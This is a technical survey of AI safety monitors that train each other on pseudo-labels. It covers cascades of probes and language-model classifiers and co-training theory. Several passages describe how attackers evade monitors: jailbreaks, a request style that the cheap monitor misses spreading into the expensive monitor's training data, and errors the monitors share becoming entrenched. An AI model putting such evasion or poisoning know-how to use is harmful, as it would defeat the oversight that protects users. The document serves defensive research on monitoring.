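# Risks of safety monitors that learn from each other's labels

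## How cheap and expensive safety monitors come to train each other

A safety monitor is a classifier that detects harmful exchanges with an AI system. It takes the user's request, the model's answer or both as input and produces a score. If the score is above a threshold, the developer blocks the answer or sends the exchange for closer review. Developers use monitors because determined users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse.

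Many developers now run a cheap monitor alongside a much more expensive one, and both need large numbers of labelled examples. People label slowly and the worst harms are rare, so developers have reason to let one monitor label the other's training examples. At best, each monitor learns to catch harmful exchanges that it used to miss. But labels can pass on mistakes as easily as corrections, and an attacker who has fooled one monitor may be able to influence the other through them. Developers have documented one-way labelling fairly well but two-way labelling hardly at all, so most evidence about the two-way case comes from older research on pairs of classifiers, from poisoning experiments and from systems such as spam filters.

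### Why developers run two monitors

The more accurate kind of monitor is usually a second language model, which the developer fine-tunes or simply prompts to classify exchanges, and it is expensive to run. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, estimate that filtering Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total compute in some launches.

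The cheap monitor is typically a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of the monitored model. Activations are the vectors of numbers that a language model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Since the main model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimated that their probes used about a millionth of the compute of language-model monitors of similar overall quality. At a strict threshold that held false alarms to 1%, however, their best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations in the test sets, while the best language-model monitor detected 55%.

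A cascade combines some of the cheap monitor's savings with some of the expensive monitor's accuracy. The cheap monitor checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the expensive monitor. If the cheap monitor costs *c*₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and a fraction *f* of exchanges reaches the expensive one, the average cost per exchange is *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂. For example, if the cheap monitor is a probe that costs 0.1% as much as the main model, the expensive monitor costs as much as the main model, and 5% of exchanges reach it, then monitoring costs 5.1% as much as running the main model. Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade to cut the cost of monitoring more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance on a fixed test set.

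Designs differ over what counts as suspicious. Cunningham's group forwarded everything that scored above a threshold. Kramár and colleagues relied on their probe when its score was very low or very high and sent the uncertain 8% in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content about biology or self-harm, which a reasoning model then reviews. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) builds a cascade into a single probe, which computes its more elaborate terms only if the simple ones leave the answer in doubt.

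When the two monitors run in parallel, both check every exchange and the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by blocking whatever either one flags. The developer has to pay to run the expensive monitor on every exchange, but that monitor can catch what the cheap one misses. A cascade skips this second check when the cheap monitor rates an exchange as harmless with high confidence, so an attacker only has to fool the weaker monitor.

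In a cascade, the expensive monitor judges only the exchanges that the cheap monitor flags. A developer who retrains the cheap monitor on those judgments will have many examples of its false alarms but none of its misses, unless the developer also sends the expensive monitor a random sample of unflagged exchanges.

### A pair of monitors in numbers

In a hypothetical example, an expensive monitor E is wrong on 10% of a training pool that is half harmful and half harmless, and a cheap monitor C is wrong on 20%. Each monitor misses harmful exchanges at the same rate as its overall error rate. Live traffic contains 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. Alone, E misses 100 of the harmful exchanges and C misses 200.

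The number of harmful exchanges that both monitors miss depends on how much their errors overlap. If the errors are independent, 20 exchanges get past both (10% of 20% of 1,000). If C misses everything that E misses, 100 do. When the monitors run in parallel and either can block, the pair catches 980 exchanges if errors are independent and 900 if they overlap completely. A cascade catches only what both monitors flag, so with the same thresholds it stops 720 exchanges if errors are independent and 800 if they overlap completely. That is a poor result for two decent monitors, so developers set the first-stage threshold low and let C forward far more exchanges than they would let it block.

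False-alarm rates do not carry over from the pool to live traffic in the same way, because the harmless half of a training pool tends to be full of exchanges that resemble harmful ones. When Kramár's group prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as a monitor, it wrongly flagged 14% of harmless security questions written to resemble attacks, but only 0.3% of ordinary short prompts. If E flagged 10% of the 999,000 harmless exchanges, it would raise 99,900 false alarms against 900 correct ones. Even at 0.3%, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms, more than three for every harmful exchange it caught. Any classifier has this problem when harms are rare, which makes its own flags a risky source of labels.

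### Where the labels come from

For many categories, harmful exchanges are rarer than one in a thousand. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's moderation system, reports self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. At that rate, a person would have to read about 5,900 random prompts to find each hateful threat, and nearly six million to collect 1,000 examples. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) similarly estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Some categories also need specialists, who don't always agree. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

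Good labels are still worth collecting. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reasons before classifying content.

Active learning makes better use of human effort by having a model choose the examples that people label. Markov and colleagues scored production traffic with their latest classifier, then gave annotators a mix of random prompts, high-scoring prompts and prompts near the decision boundary. This method found up to 22 times more undesired content than random sampling. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a similar approach for another family of monitors, in which early versions of the model labelled new data so that annotators could concentrate on the hardest cases. In both projects, people still made the final decision on those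 cases.

Pseudo-labels remove the person. A pseudo-label is a training label that a model produces, and it comes in two forms. A hard label is a plain verdict, harmful or harmless. A soft label is a probability *q*, and training on it usually means minimising the cross-entropy loss

−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the probability that the learning monitor, the student, assigns to harm. The loss is lowest at *p* = *q*. So if the labelling monitor, the teacher, gives an exchange a 0.6 chance of being harmful, a soft label pulls the student towards 0.6, while a hard label rounds the value up to 1 and pulls the student towards certainty. Soft labels preserve doubt where the teacher had some. They offer little protection against confident mistakes: a harmful exchange with *q* = 0.02 teaches nearly the same wrong lesson in either form.

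Two monitors can also share a source of labels without labelling data for each other. Cunningham's group trained all its classifiers, cheap and expensive, on about 70,000 prompts that Claude 3.5 models wrote on request, half of them harmful. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to write their training data and label their test sets, and checked part of the test sets by hand. Any systematic error in the generating model's output can then reach both monitors. Kramár's group used a more expensive method for its short attack prompts and had cybersecurity experts select and label them.

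### Four ways to arrange the labelling

**The expensive monitor labels training data for the cheap one.** This is ordinary distillation. It is the only one of the four arrangements that is well documented publicly for cheap and expensive safety monitors. The developer hopes to get close to E's accuracy at C's cost.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) had six language models answer prompts from two public datasets, and used Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter monitor from Meta, to label each answer safe or unsafe. They then trained a linear probe on each model's activations to predict those labels, using 600 examples per dataset. The probes ranked an unsafe answer above a safe one 96.5% of the time on one dataset and 88.6% on the other. But Llama Guard also supplied the test labels, so these figures measure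 agreement with Llama Guard, including agreement with its errors.

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) avoids that problem by keeping teacher-made labels out of its benchmark. It also uses the benchmark to choose the teacher. The best candidate, again Llama Guard 3, was still rather weak, with a macro-F1 of 0.517. (Macro-F1 averages a combined measure of precision and detection over the harm categories, and a perfect classifier scores 1.) Other examples include the compact monitor for phone-operating agents in *MobileGrail* (2026), which learns from Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts on 21,605 steps, and the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which was trained on soft labels from a larger classifier.

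**The cheap monitor labels training data for the expensive one.** C is wrong twice as often as E, but it can label all traffic for almost nothing, and a probe can use activations, which a text-reading monitor has no access to. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its probe and its external classifier each catch things the other misses. In the running example with independent errors, C flags 80 of the 100 harmful exchanges that E misses.

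Finding those 80 is difficult. On the balanced pool, again assuming independent errors, the two monitors disagree on 26% of examples, and C is right in 8 of every 26 disagreements. If E adopted all of C's labels, it would gain more errors than it lost, so the developer needs a way to identify the disagreements in which C is right. No published safety system is known to train its expensive monitor on its cheap monitor's labels.

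In mutual training, each monitor labels examples for the other. The aim is for both to help widen the pair's coverage, the range of harmful exchanges it catches. In the original version, co-training, each classifier uses a different set of features, or view. A probe on activations and a language model reading text seem well suited to this, but the gain depends on whether the two views and their errors meet certain conditions, which they may not.

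No published pair of cheap and expensive monitors is known to work this way either. The closest example is in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of monitors from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team split its training data in half, trained a strict and a lenient model on each half, and had them label the other half. It labelled an example "controversial" when the two models' verdicts conflicted. The team then split and relabelled the data again, with a 32-billion-parameter model as teacher, which corrected more of the annotations. Labels passed in both directions, but between models with the same role and over a fixed number of steps.

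OpenAI's 2022 system included a more cautious version of the same idea. Models trained on each half of the data checked the labels of the other half, and people audited a sample of the disagreements before anyone changed a label. In *BingoGuard* (2025), the monitor from one training round and two outside monitors label candidate responses for the next round. Developers disclose little about how they label production traffic, so the lack of a published example is weak evidence about what they do in private.

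**The developer keeps only examples on which both monitors agree**, to get cleaner labels. Qwen trained its streaming monitor, which classifies an answer token by token, on data filtered this way. A token counted as the start of unsafe content only if it met two conditions. First, a set of language models wrote continuations from that point, and the team's other monitor, which judges complete answers, had to flag at least 85% of them. Second, a separate language model had to judge the text up to that point unsafe.

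If E and C make independent errors, the filter keeps 74% of the pool, and only 2.7% of the labels it keeps are wrong. If their errors overlap completely, it keeps 90% of the pool, but 11.1% of those labels are wrong, and the developer would have done slightly better to trust E alone. The filter discards every disagreement, and so loses every case where one monitor could have corrected the other.

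### Three possible outcomes

Developers want training to widen coverage. If the monitors' errors are independent, C flags 80 harmful exchanges that E misses, and E flags 180 that C misses. If each monitor learns to catch many of the exchanges it missed, and training does little damage elsewhere, both improve.

The second possibility is that shared errors become entrenched. The 20 exchanges that both monitors miss (or the 100, with complete overlap) are labeled harmless in both training sets. Because the monitors agree, nothing marks these labels as errors. Further training can then make each monitor more confident in the mistake, an effect known as confirmation bias. Only a label from outside the pair can correct it. A person reading random traffic would find one of the 20 about once in 50,000 exchanges.

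Finally, an adversary may corrupt both monitors. Suppose an attacker finds a style of request that C scores as harmless, and sends many requests in that style. They enter E's training data with C's labels, so E learns to let the same style through, and its new verdicts then confirm C's. This is poisoning, which means planting examples in training data so that the trained model makes mistakes the attacker chose. The attacker needs no access to E. The obstacle to this attack is the stock of anchor labels, which are trusted, usually human, and which neither monitor can overwrite.

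## What theory says about two classifiers that label for each other

Computer scientists have worked on the theory of mutual training since 1998, mostly with web pages and other text in mind. They have proved that, under several sets of conditions, two classifiers can improve by labelling examples for each other. Most of the proofs assume that each classifier can learn the task from the features it sees, and that the two do not make too many of the same mistakes. The proofs differ most in how they express the second requirement. The earliest work stated it so strictly that hardly any real data could meet it.

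### The co-training algorithm

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, wanted to find course home pages on university websites. One view of a page was the words on it, and the other was the words in links pointing to it. Their algorithm starts with a small set *L* of labelled examples and a large set *U* of unlabelled ones:

1. Move *u* random examples from *U* into a small pool.
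2. Train classifier *h*₁ on *L* using only the first view, and classifier *h*₂ on *L* using only the second.
3. Let each classifier pick the *p* examples in the pool that it most confidently rates positive and the *n* that it most confidently rates negative.
4. Add these examples to *L* with the labels that the classifiers gave them.
5. Refill the pool with 2*p* + 2*n* random examples from *U* and go back to step 2, stopping after *k* rounds.

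Blum and Mitchell started with 12 labelled pages and ran 30 rounds with a pool of 75 unlabelled pages. Co-training cut the error rate of the page-text classifier from 12.9% to 6.2%. The link-text classifier, which had fewer words to use, improved only from 12.4% to 11.6%. The error rate of a combined classifier, which multiplied the two classifiers' probabilities, fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. These are averages over five random splits of one data set, on which always answering "not a course page" would give an error rate of 22%.

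In each round, each classifier added one positive example and three negative ones to match the share of course pages in the data. This step is harder to apply to monitors. If one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, a random pool of 75 contains no harmful exchange 93% of the time, yet each monitor would still have to add its most suspicious example to *L* as "harmful". A developer would need a much larger pool, or one with a higher share of suspicious traffic, and would also have to estimate how common harm is in that pool.

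In Blum and Mitchell's version, both classifiers train on everything in *L*, including labels they made themselves. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) analyses a common variant in which each classifier trains only on the original labels and the other classifier's pseudo-labels. Leaving out a classifier's own labels reduces the risk of over-fitting.

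### Why independent mistakes do little damage

Blum and Mitchell made two assumptions about the views. The first, sufficiency, is that each view alone contains enough information to determine the correct label. The second, conditional independence, is that among examples with the same true label, knowing one view does not help predict the other. Among course pages, for instance, the words in a link to a page would not help predict the words on that page.

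Given these assumptions, they proved that a weak classifier on one view is enough to train an accurate classifier on the other, using only unlabelled examples. The proof treats the weak classifier's predictions as noisy labels. Suppose it wrongly labels a fraction *α* of the positive examples as negative, and a fraction *β* of the negative examples as positive. Because of conditional independence, once the true label is fixed, these mistakes are unrelated to the features the student sees, so the student has no pattern of mistakes to learn.

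A learner that can handle ordinary random noise can also handle this kind, provided that *α* + *β* is less than 1. Blum and Mitchell showed that

*α* + *β* = 1 − *c*(*q* − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *r*)),

where *r* is the share of all examples that are positive, *c* is the share that the teacher flags as positive, and *q* is the share of its flags that are correct. The sum is below 1 whenever *q* is greater than *r*, so the teacher's flags only have to be right more often than random flags would be.

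For example, suppose a monitor misses 60% of harmful exchanges and flags 1% of harmless ones, so that *α* + *β* = 0.61. A student that gave each kind of exchange its most common label would call everything harmless, since even harmful exchanges get that label 60% of the time. The proof avoids this by flipping some labels at random. If the developer changes a random 37% of the "harmless" labels to "harmful", about 62% of labels are correct for both harmful and harmless exchanges, and the student can learn the right answer from the majority. A developer would more likely lower the student's threshold for flagging an exchange, which has much the same effect.

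So a student can end up far better than its teacher. But suppose the teacher is a monitor that misses harmful requests mainly when they are written in verse. If the student can recognise verse, it can pick up this pattern and learn to label harmful requests in verse as harmless. More data from the same teacher would reinforce the error.

Blum and Mitchell found conditional independence somewhat plausible for web pages, because different people usually write a page and the links to it. But they pointed out that their theorem makes the assumption look less plausible, because the theorem implies that almost no labelled data is needed.

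### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

*PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) proved that a developer with little labelled data can use the two classifiers' agreement on unlabelled data to judge how accurate they are, again assuming conditionally independent views. Under that assumption, only the true label connects the two classifiers' verdicts. If the verdicts vary from example to example and still usually match, both classifiers must be tracking the label.

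The bound takes a simple form when there are two classes, both classifiers always give an answer, and the sample is large enough to ignore sampling error. Take the examples that *h*₂ puts in a given class, and let *d* be the share of them that *h*₁ puts in the other class. If *d* is below one half for both classes, then the error rate of *h*₁ on true members of that class is at most

*d* / (1 − 2*d*).

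If *d* is 5%, the error rate is at most 5.6%, but the bound loosens quickly as disagreement grows. In the running example, E is wrong on 10% of a balanced pool and C on 20%, so *d* is 26% if their errors are independent. The upper bound on E's error rate is then 54%, more than five times the true rate.

Agreement also cannot show which class is which. Two classifiers that get every label backwards agree just as often as two that are always right, so a few trusted labels are still necessary. Blum and Mitchell noted that two classifiers that always answer "positive", or always answer "negative", also agree perfectly. The condition on *d* excludes such pairs because it must hold for both classes, and if a monitor never flags anything, there are no flagged examples on which to measure *d*.

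The condition is very demanding for rare harms, because each monitor has to flag more than half of what the other flags. Suppose that 1,000 of a million exchanges are harmful, and that E catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 0.3% of the harmless ones, for a total of 3,897 flags. If C catches 80% of the harmful exchanges, wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones and makes errors independent of E's, it flags only about 750 of E's 3,897, or 19%. C could flag more than half of them only if the two monitors shared many false alarms, but then their errors would not be independent. No level of agreement would therefore make the guarantee apply at these error rates.

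Dasgupta and colleagues proved their bound for all pairs of classifiers at once, so it still applies after the two have trained each other. The bound requires that each classifier use only its own view and that the views remain independent. It also includes a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe the classifiers. This penalty would be enormous for a monitor with billions of parameters, but the developer can avoid it by measuring disagreement on fresh traffic that neither monitor has trained on.

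### Conditions weaker than independence

Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, showed that co-training can also work when the views are weakly dependent. As Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, formulated the condition in 2004, there has to be a constant *α* greater than zero such that

Pr(*S*₂ | *S*₁) ≥ *α* Pr(*S*₂)

for any set *S*₁ of positive examples defined by the first view and any set *S*₂ defined by the second. (This *α* has nothing to do with the noise rate above.) Full independence corresponds to *α* = 1. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and fraud makes up 10% of harmful exchanges. Then fraud has to make up at least 5% of any group of harmful exchanges that the probe can pick out.

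This means that even a very narrow group of examples from one classifier is a usable sample of all the positives, and a single round of labelling is enough. If E learns to recognise 99% of the harmful exchanges that C finds, it will also recognise at least 98% of all harmful exchanges, because its miss rate can grow by at most a factor of 1/*α*.

Harmful exchanges are probably too varied for this. A probe that recognises only requests about weapons would give E no examples of fraud, so *α* would have to be zero.

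Balcan and colleagues proposed a much weaker condition called expansion. Suppose each classifier is confident about some of the positive examples and has no opinion on the rest. The distribution is expanding if, for some *ε* greater than zero,

Pr(exactly one is confident) ≥ *ε* × min[Pr(both are confident), Pr(neither is confident)],

whichever sets of examples the classifiers are confident about. So until they have covered all the positives, there are always some that one classifier recognises and the other doesn't. Those are the examples from which the second classifier can learn.

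One of their examples divides the data into clusters. In terms of monitors, suppose that exchanges with similar activations form one set of clusters and exchanges with similar text form another, and that each activation cluster overlaps with three text clusters. When the probe recognises one activation cluster, it can teach E about the three text clusters. Some exchanges in those belong to other activation clusters, so E can teach the probe about these in turn. If the clusters are well connected, recognition eventually spreads to all of them, although each round adds only a little. Balcan and colleagues proved that the necessary number of rounds is roughly proportional to

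(1/*ε*) × [log(1/final error) + 1/initial coverage].

Wang and Zhou used a similar picture to work out when co-training can label everything. Every unlabelled example has to connect to a labelled one through a chain of similar examples, where each link can come from either view. Co-training will therefore never label an attack whose text and activations both resemble nothing in the labelled data, however long the monitors train. Where chains from both classes reach an example, those from the correct class must also have more influence.

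### Confident mistakes

Expansion is a weaker assumption about the data than independence, but the proof needs a stronger assumption about the classifiers. Balcan and colleagues assume that a classifier is never "confident but wrong", meaning that it may miss positive examples but never flags a negative one. Some simple classifiers can achieve this. If the positives fill a rectangle, for example, a learner can draw the smallest rectangle around those it has seen and flag only what falls inside. Neural networks have no such guarantee, least of all when attackers are searching for their confident mistakes.

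The proof also uses only positive pseudo-labels, so a classifier that doesn't recognise an example passes on no label. If monitors were trained this way, a harmful exchange that both missed would stay unlabelled. In ordinary mutual training, monitors pass on negative labels too, so the same exchange could enter the training data as "harmless".

Balcan and colleagues also approximated what happens when classifiers make confident mistakes. They supposed that the two views point to opposite classes for a fraction *η* of examples, so each round spreads some positive labels to negative examples. While coverage is low, the share of positives that the classifiers recognise doubles every few rounds. Over the same period, the share of negatives that they wrongly flag also doubles, and grows by a further *η* times the coverage.

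Suppose that *η* is 1% and that the classifiers start by recognising 1% of positives without any false alarms. After five doublings they recognise 32% of positives and wrongly flag 0.8% of negatives. Progress looks excellent at this stage, but soon few positives are left to find, while the false alarms keep growing. If the data is half positive and half negative, accuracy peaks when the share of positives recognised and the share of negatives wrongly flagged add up to 100%, and then it falls. The paper's simulations showed the same pattern with noise rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%.

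Two monitors that learn from each other's flags could also keep adding false alarms after they had found most of the harm. Harmless exchanges vastly outnumber harmful ones in live traffic, so false alarms would have much more room to grow. A developer who tracked only the number of harmful exchanges caught would see steady improvement throughout.

### How much the classifiers must disagree

Wang and Zhou asked how different the two classifiers need to be at the start, whatever the source of the difference. Their analysis covers both classifiers that see different sets of features and classifiers that see the same features but use different learning algorithms. This makes it the most relevant of these theories to monitors.

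The theory assumes that each classifier can represent the correct answer and that training finds the classifier that best fits its labels. Each teacher labels a random selection of examples. The theory treats random selection as a worst case, because choosing confident examples helps only if the confidence is reliable.

Let *e*₁ be the student's initial error rate, *e*₂ the teacher's, *l* the number of original labels and *u* the number of pseudo-labels. Let *d*′ be the disagreement between the retrained student and the teacher that labelled its data. After one round, the student's error rate is very likely to be at most

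*e*₁√(1 + *u*/*l*) − (*u*/*l*)(*d*′ − *e*₂).

More disagreement with the teacher gives a better guarantee because the student fits the training data at least as well as a perfect classifier would. A perfect classifier would disagree with the teacher on the fraction *e*₂ of pseudo-labels that are wrong. If the student disagrees with more than that fraction, it must make up for this by fitting the original, correct labels very well. The square-root term allows for bad luck in sampling.

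The bound is lower than the student's initial error rate if *d*′ is greater than *e*₂ + *e*₁/2. Wang and Zhou also proved that retraining on a teacher's labels does not, on average, move the student further away from that teacher. The initial disagreement *d* is therefore at least as large as *d*′, and must itself pass the threshold. For both classifiers to have a guarantee of improvement, they need

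*d* > max(*e*₁ + *e*₂/2, *e*₂ + *e*₁/2).

This condition is necessary for the guarantee but not sufficient, because the disagreement can start above the threshold and be below it after training.

Let *b* be the shared error, the fraction of examples that both classifiers get wrong. When there are only two possible labels, the classifiers disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right, so

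*d* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*b*.

In the running example, the error rates are 10% for E and 20% for C. A guarantee is possible for C if disagreement is above 0.10 + 0.20/2 = 0.20, and for E if it is above 0.20 + 0.10/2 = 0.25. Guarantees are therefore possible for both only if disagreement is above 0.25.

| Shared error *b* | Disagreement *d* | C's condition (above 0.20) | E's condition (above 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
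| 0.02 (independent errors) | 0.26 | met | met |
| 0.04 | 0.22 | met | not met |
| 0.08 | 0.14 | not met | not met |
| 0.10 (complete overlap) | 0.10 | not met | not met |

In general, the shared error must be less than a quarter of the smaller error rate, which here means less than 2.5% of the pool. Independent errors narrowly meet this condition. When errors are independent, the condition amounts to the worse classifier being wrong less than 25% of the time. With moderate overlap, as in the second row, the theory may still guarantee that C can learn from E but not that E can learn from C.

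Falling below the threshold removes the guarantee but does not prove that training will do harm. If *b* is 0.08, E is still right and C wrong on 12% of the pool, so C has plenty to learn from E. E has less to learn from C, which is right where E is wrong on only 2% of the pool. The bounds in "When a student model corrects its teacher and when it copies the error" address the separate question of whether a student can learn from a teacher's correct labels without copying its mistakes.

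A developer can estimate the shared error without finding the shared mistakes. They can measure the two error rates on a sample with trusted labels, measure the disagreement on unlabelled data, and rearrange the formula to get *b* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ − *d*)/2. The estimate's accuracy depends on the trusted sample, and the margin in this example is small. If the developer put E's error rate at 10% when it was really 12%, the estimate of *b* would be one percentage point too low.

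### Why the improvement runs out

Even under ideal conditions, the guarantee covers only part of the possible improvement. As the student improves, its disagreement with the old teacher shrinks towards the teacher's error rate, and the condition stops holding. Wang and Zhou showed that if two classifiers have independent views and start with error rates of at most one in six, the condition can hold until their errors fall to between half and three-quarters of their starting values. C's 20% is slightly too high for that theorem, but the same calculation works for C and E. In the first round, the condition can hold until C's error rate falls from 20% to 12.5% and E's from 10% to about 8.3%.

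Wang and Zhou also proved that after enough rounds, further training hardly changes the classifiers. Their theorem does not give the level at which disagreement between the classifiers settles, but they argue less formally that it will fall close to zero, because each classifier keeps training on the other's labels. Each classifier then receives much the same labels from its partner as it would have given itself, so mutual training becomes self-training. More rounds after that can make the classifiers worse, as researchers have observed in work covered in "Experiments on models that train on their own or each other's labels".

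Wang and Zhou tested these predictions on four small data sets and averaged each result over 100 runs. Disagreement generally fell or levelled off, but when they started with just 12 labelled web pages, it rose for several rounds before it fell. The initial classifiers had learned very little, and at first the extra examples let each one learn more from its own view. The rise is compatible with the theorem because the theorem compares a retrained student with the old version of its teacher, and the teacher is changing too.

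They also paired the same support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, with two different partners, and it improved more with the partner that disagreed with it more. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Cotraining Makes Strong Semi-Supervised Segmentor*, derived a bound of the same general form for neural networks that divide images into labelled regions. The guarantee gets worse as the two networks become more alike.

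Of the designs compared, the one whose two classifiers made the most similar predictions used a single network to extract features and two small output layers to label them. With 331 labelled images and only mild image distortions during training, this design scored 59.0 on a measure of overlap with the correct regions, while two separate networks scored 65.7. Training on the labelled images alone, without pseudo-labels, scored 61.2. With twice as many labelled images, the shared design was still slightly worse than training without pseudo-labels, and with four times as many it was slightly better.

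A similar problem could arise if a developer fine-tuned the compute-intensive monitor from the same model whose activations the probe reads, because both monitors would rely on closely related features. Li and colleagues caution, though, that agreement alone is not enough to judge a training method.

### How well monitors fit the theory

A probe classifies a model's activations, which the model computes from text. If the language-model monitor receives all of that text, its view contains everything that determines the probe's view. The two views would then be conditionally independent only if the activations reflected nothing about an exchange except whether it is harmful. But activations also reflect topic, language and style, which the language-model monitor can detect too. The independence theorems therefore do not apply to this pair, although the two monitors' mistakes may still differ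 enough to meet Wang and Zhou's condition.

Newer theory has not removed this obstacle. Pan and Woodard (2025), in *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training Under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift*, still assume that each view is sufficient and that the views are conditionally independent. They bound a retrained classifier's error by a weighted average of its own error and its partner's, plus a small constant, and conclude that the larger of the two errors shrinks by a fixed factor each round, up to the constant. This does not follow from the bound, because if both classifiers start with an error rate of 10%, any weighted average of the two is still 10%. For the running pair, an equal weighting would even allow E's error rate to rise from 10% to 15%.

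Sufficiency is also doubtful. A linear probe may be unable to represent the boundary between harmful and harmless exchanges, even with unlimited correct labels. Both monitors may also lack the same information, such as whether a question about a security flaw comes from the system's owner or an intruder. They will then share some errors from the start, and exchanging labels cannot correct those errors.

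Any test based on total disagreement has a further problem when harm is rare. In the live-traffic example, suppose C now misses every harmful exchange that E misses, while their false alarms remain independent. In a million exchanges, E makes 3,097 errors and C makes 10,190. They share 100 misses and about 30 false alarms, so they disagree on about 13,027 exchanges. The pair passes because this is above Wang and Zhou's threshold of about 11,739.

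Yet C cannot correct any of E's misses, because it misses every harmful exchange that E misses. The false alarms are so numerous that they hide this overlap. Among the 1,000 harmful exchanges, the monitors disagree on only 10%, below the 25% threshold. A developer who cares about coverage would have to check the condition separately on harmful exchanges. That requires a representative sample of them, and pseudo-labels were supposed to solve the problem of finding one.

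The same imbalance makes high agreement easy to achieve. If one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, two monitors that always answer "harmless" agree on every exchange and are right 99.9% of the time. They meet neither Wang and Zhou's condition nor that of Dasgupta and colleagues, but a developer who looked only at overall accuracy and agreement could easily think they work very well.

Mutual training can also make agreement less informative. When E and C make independent errors on the balanced pool, they agree on 74% of the examples, and only 2.7% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If C then learns to copy E exactly, C improves and agreement rises to 100%, but 10% of the agreed labels are now wrong because C repeats all of E's errors.

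If the two monitors' views were conditionally independent, C could not copy E in this way, because E's mistakes would look random in C's view. The danger comes from features available to both monitors. An attacker can increase this danger by sending many requests in a style that both misclassify, even if the monitors' mistakes on ordinary traffic are largely independent. A low disagreement rate on last month's traffic is then no evidence about the new requests.

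To study how much correlation matters, Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2002) built text-classification problems in which they controlled how strongly the views were correlated and how often they were incompatible. None of the existing semi-supervised methods they tried was robust across the full range. Their own method, Co-EMT, which combined pseudo-labelling with active learning, outperformed the others. They suggest that the human labels made up for the correlation between views. For a pair of monitors, at least some of those labels would have to come from exchanges on which the two agree, because they agree when they make the same error.

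## When a student model corrects its teacher and when it copies the error

Disagreement conditions describe how much two monitors must differ overall, but not which of a teacher's mistakes a student will copy. A newer line of theory addresses that question. It grew out of research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and often becomes more accurate than the weaker model. The theory suits monitors because it doesn't require separate views and allows one model to be much stronger than the other.

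### The origin of weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this kind of training at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on the result. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

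(student − teacher) / (large model with correct labels − teacher).

If the teacher is right 70% of the time and the large model could reach 90%, a student that reaches 80% has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap between their teacher and a student trained on correct labels. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer. Predicting preferences is arguably closer to monitoring, since it also means judging a model's answers, so the results on language tasks may be too optimistic for monitors.

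The kind of error mattered as well as the number of errors. In one experiment, the students were linear probes. When the teacher was a probe that read some of the same features, the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes and barely improved on it. The team then took correct labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the teacher's accuracy. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels were. In another experiment, the team made copying trivial by writing the teacher's verdict into every prompt. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

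Outside these artificial set-ups, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

### How similar examples expose a mistake

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, distinguish two ways in which a student can outdo its teacher. Pseudolabel correction means that the student is more accurate than the teacher's labels on the examples that the teacher labelled. Coverage expansion means that the student does well on examples where the teacher gave no label, for instance because it was not confident. ("Coverage" here is the share of examples with a teacher's label, not the range of harmful exchanges that a pair of monitors catches.)

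In their theory, every example has a neighbourhood, a set of similar examples such as its paraphrases. A student is robust at an example if it gives the example and all its neighbours the same label.

Suppose a teacher labels a request for a phishing email as harmless because the request mentions a training exercise, but correctly labels several paraphrases that don't mention the exercise as harmful. A student that is robust to paraphrasing has to give every version the same label. If it copies the error, it also labels the paraphrases harmless and disagrees with most of the teacher's labels. It fits those labels better by calling every version harmful, which corrects the teacher's error.

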